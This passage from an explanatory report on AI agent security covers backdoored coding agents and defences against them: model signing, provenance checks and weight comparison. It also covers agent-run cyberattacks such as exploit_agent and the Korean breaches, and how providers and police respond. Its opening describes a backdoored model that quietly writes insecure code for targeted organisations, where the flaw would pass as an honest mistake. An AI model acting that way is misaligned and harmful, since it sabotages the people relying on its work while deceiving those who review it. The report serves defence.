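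None of these limits stops an agent from doing harm through the work it is assigned. A backdoored coding agent, for example, could add a security flaw to the code it writes. Rescorla describes a model that writes insecure code only when it works for particular organisations. The agent doesn't need a password or an outside connection, because the company itself installs the flawed program on its servers, where the attacker can exploit it. Even if someone finds the flaw, it may look like an honest mistake, since ordinary models also write insecure code.

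The company can review and test the agent's code before using it, as it would with code from a stranger. It can also have a model from a different supplier check the code, since that model is less likely to have the same backdoor. Either method may miss a subtle flaw, and careful review takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Provenance, signatures and updates

Containment can't prevent this kind of sabotage, so it still matters where a model came from. Zeng and colleagues advise users to prefer official releases and to ask vendors which base model they started from, what they changed and what evidence they have from audits. They also warn that a model's popularity is not evidence of its safety. A model's history can be hard to reconstruct. Stalnaker (2025) examined 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*,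 and noted how little anyone knew about the supply-chain relationships behind such models.

A digital signature can establish part of this history. The publisher first puts the weights $W$ through a hash function $H$, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing even one weight produces a completely different number. The publisher then combines this number with a secret key:

$$\text{signature} = \text{Sign}\bigl(k_{\text{secret}},\, H(W)\bigr)$$

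Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. The check fails if somebody changed the weights after the publisher signed them.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved *Signing ML Artifacts* in September 2025 to promote model signing. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format that keeps the signature in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes another option, which uses a short-lived certificate to link the signature to the automated process that produced the model. The publisher then doesn't need to guard a permanent secret key.

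OpenSSF describes a model hub that automatically verifies signatures for its users and displays a "signed" status. Only authorised people can sign for an organisation, and the hub records each signing in a log. Publishers can check this log for signatures they didn't make.

Figures on adoption are scarce. HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, says that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the OpenSSF format, but this doesn't show how many of their models have valid signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three other registries because no up-to-date figures existed. Few publishers on Hugging Face sign their models even now.

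Even if every model were signed, signatures would stop only some attackers. They protect against someone who changes the file on its way to the user, such as an intruder in the hub's storage. The signature will still be valid if an outsider has poisoned the training data or an insider edits the weights before the publisher signs them. A dishonest supplier can sign its own backdoored model. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft warns that attackers could also reach the weights through a compromised account or development pipeline. If that account or pipeline can sign models, the altered model will have a valid signature too.

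Comparing a model with its declared base model can reveal some of these changes. Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after every update. The scanners for Lazarus edits raise too many false alarms to justify rejecting a model automatically, but a company can keep running the old version while someone investigates a suspicious update. The comparison works best when the supplier has only fine-tuned or lightly edited the earlier model, because a version trained from scratch will differ in nearly every weight.

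Zeng and colleagues want model hubs to scan every model and show its origin and audit status before anyone can download it. They also recommend testing agent platforms with backdoored models to see whether the platforms' permissions and network limits work.

Customers who rent access to a hosted model can't make these checks. Rescorla notes that the provider can change the model at any time and could make it treat particular customers differently. Apple and Meta run some AI on servers that let users verify which software is running. Knowing which software is running doesn't prove that the model behaves correctly, and most such commercial systems can't withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Customers who run the harness themselves can still limit which of the model's commands it carries out.

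### When the attacker owns the agent

An owner who uses an agent to break into other people's systems controls the harness and has no reason to restrict the agent. A publisher can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so Rescorla recommends concentrating on the effects of misuse. The targets, the companies whose services the agent uses, and the police can still hinder the attacker.

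In November 2026, Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system, which Google calls exploit_agent, watches for security updates to widely used software. It compares the code before and after each update to find the flaw it fixes, then writes an attack and runs it automatically. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

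The most direct defence against this system is to install updates quickly. After the developers of PHP, a common programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, although most didn't work. Updates can't protect against flaws that developers don't yet know about. Google counted 22 such flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count doesn't show how many of those flaws attackers found with AI.

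The tools in Google's report are fast but leave obvious traces, so a target that monitors its systems may notice an attack. Narrow permissions and temporary credentials also help by limiting what an agent can do with a web server it has taken over.

Many targets have weaknesses that they could fix. In October 2026, South Korea's Financial Services Commission said that suspected agent-driven attacks had affected 16 financial firms since the start of the month and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 (23%) of the 555 firms they had reviewed. The authorities were also considering looser rules on network separation so that firms could use more AI in their defences (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Looser rules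 could improve detection, but separate networks limit how far an intruder can get.

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Rescorla cites Mozilla's report that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla had early access to Mythos, whereas most developers have to compete with attackers who have similar tools. Rescorla therefore suggests that governments concentrate on critical systems, such as hospitals and power supplies, and on widely used open-source software that no large company supports.

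Attackers also depend on services that other companies run. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker behind the Korean bank breaches used ARTEX together with three models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A company that hosts a model can refuse suspicious requests or close the attacker's account. But an attacker who already uses several models can switch to another, and exploit_agent ran some of its models on the attackers' own machines. Rescorla thinks that providers can at best force attackers to use open-weight models, which are slightly less capable and require attackers to supply their own computers.

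Providers also have to distinguish attackers from ordinary customers. Anthropic has done this for a different kind of abuse, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own model. It reported more than three million such exchanges by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and said that Chinese laboratories used networks of intermediary computers to hide where their requests came from. OpenAI reportedly handled more than two billion queries a day in 2025, so three million exchanges would be about 0.15% of one day's traffic at that volume.

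A single criminal's agents might be even harder to spot. One hacker allegedly used agents to breach more than 100 companies' websites, and researchers estimated that the campaign cost about $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is less than $50 per company, so higher prices for AI services would hardly deter such an attacker. Otto doesn't report that any provider closed the accounts of the hackers behind exploit_agent.

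The police can pursue the owner instead of the agent. In October 2026, Seoul police announced South Korea's first arrests in a large AI-assisted hacking case (何, 2026, *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*). The suspects allegedly stole more than 8.2 million personal records from about 90 organisations over 13 months. From 31 August, the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old who had once run simulated attacks for a security company, used a coding agent and ARTEX to break into 60 companies in 44 days. The other 30 or so break-ins took about a year, so the rate rose roughly sixteenfold. More experience may explain part of the increase. The police said that attacks on this scale used to require a hacking group.

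Reports differ on how many people the police arrested. 何 puts the number at seven, while The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) describes only the alleged ringleader as detained and says police were questioning the others. The group had demanded 360 million won in total from 38 of its victims. The arrests came too late to prevent the thefts, but detaining an owner stops that person from starting another attack.

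Finding the owner can be much harder. In the Korean bank case, investigators had traced 33 internet addresses by 6 October, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Two days later, the police still didn't know whether they were looking for one person or a group. CrowdStrike suspected a Chinese-speaking attacker who was after money. If the attacker was outside South Korea, the police would probably need another government's help to make an arrest.
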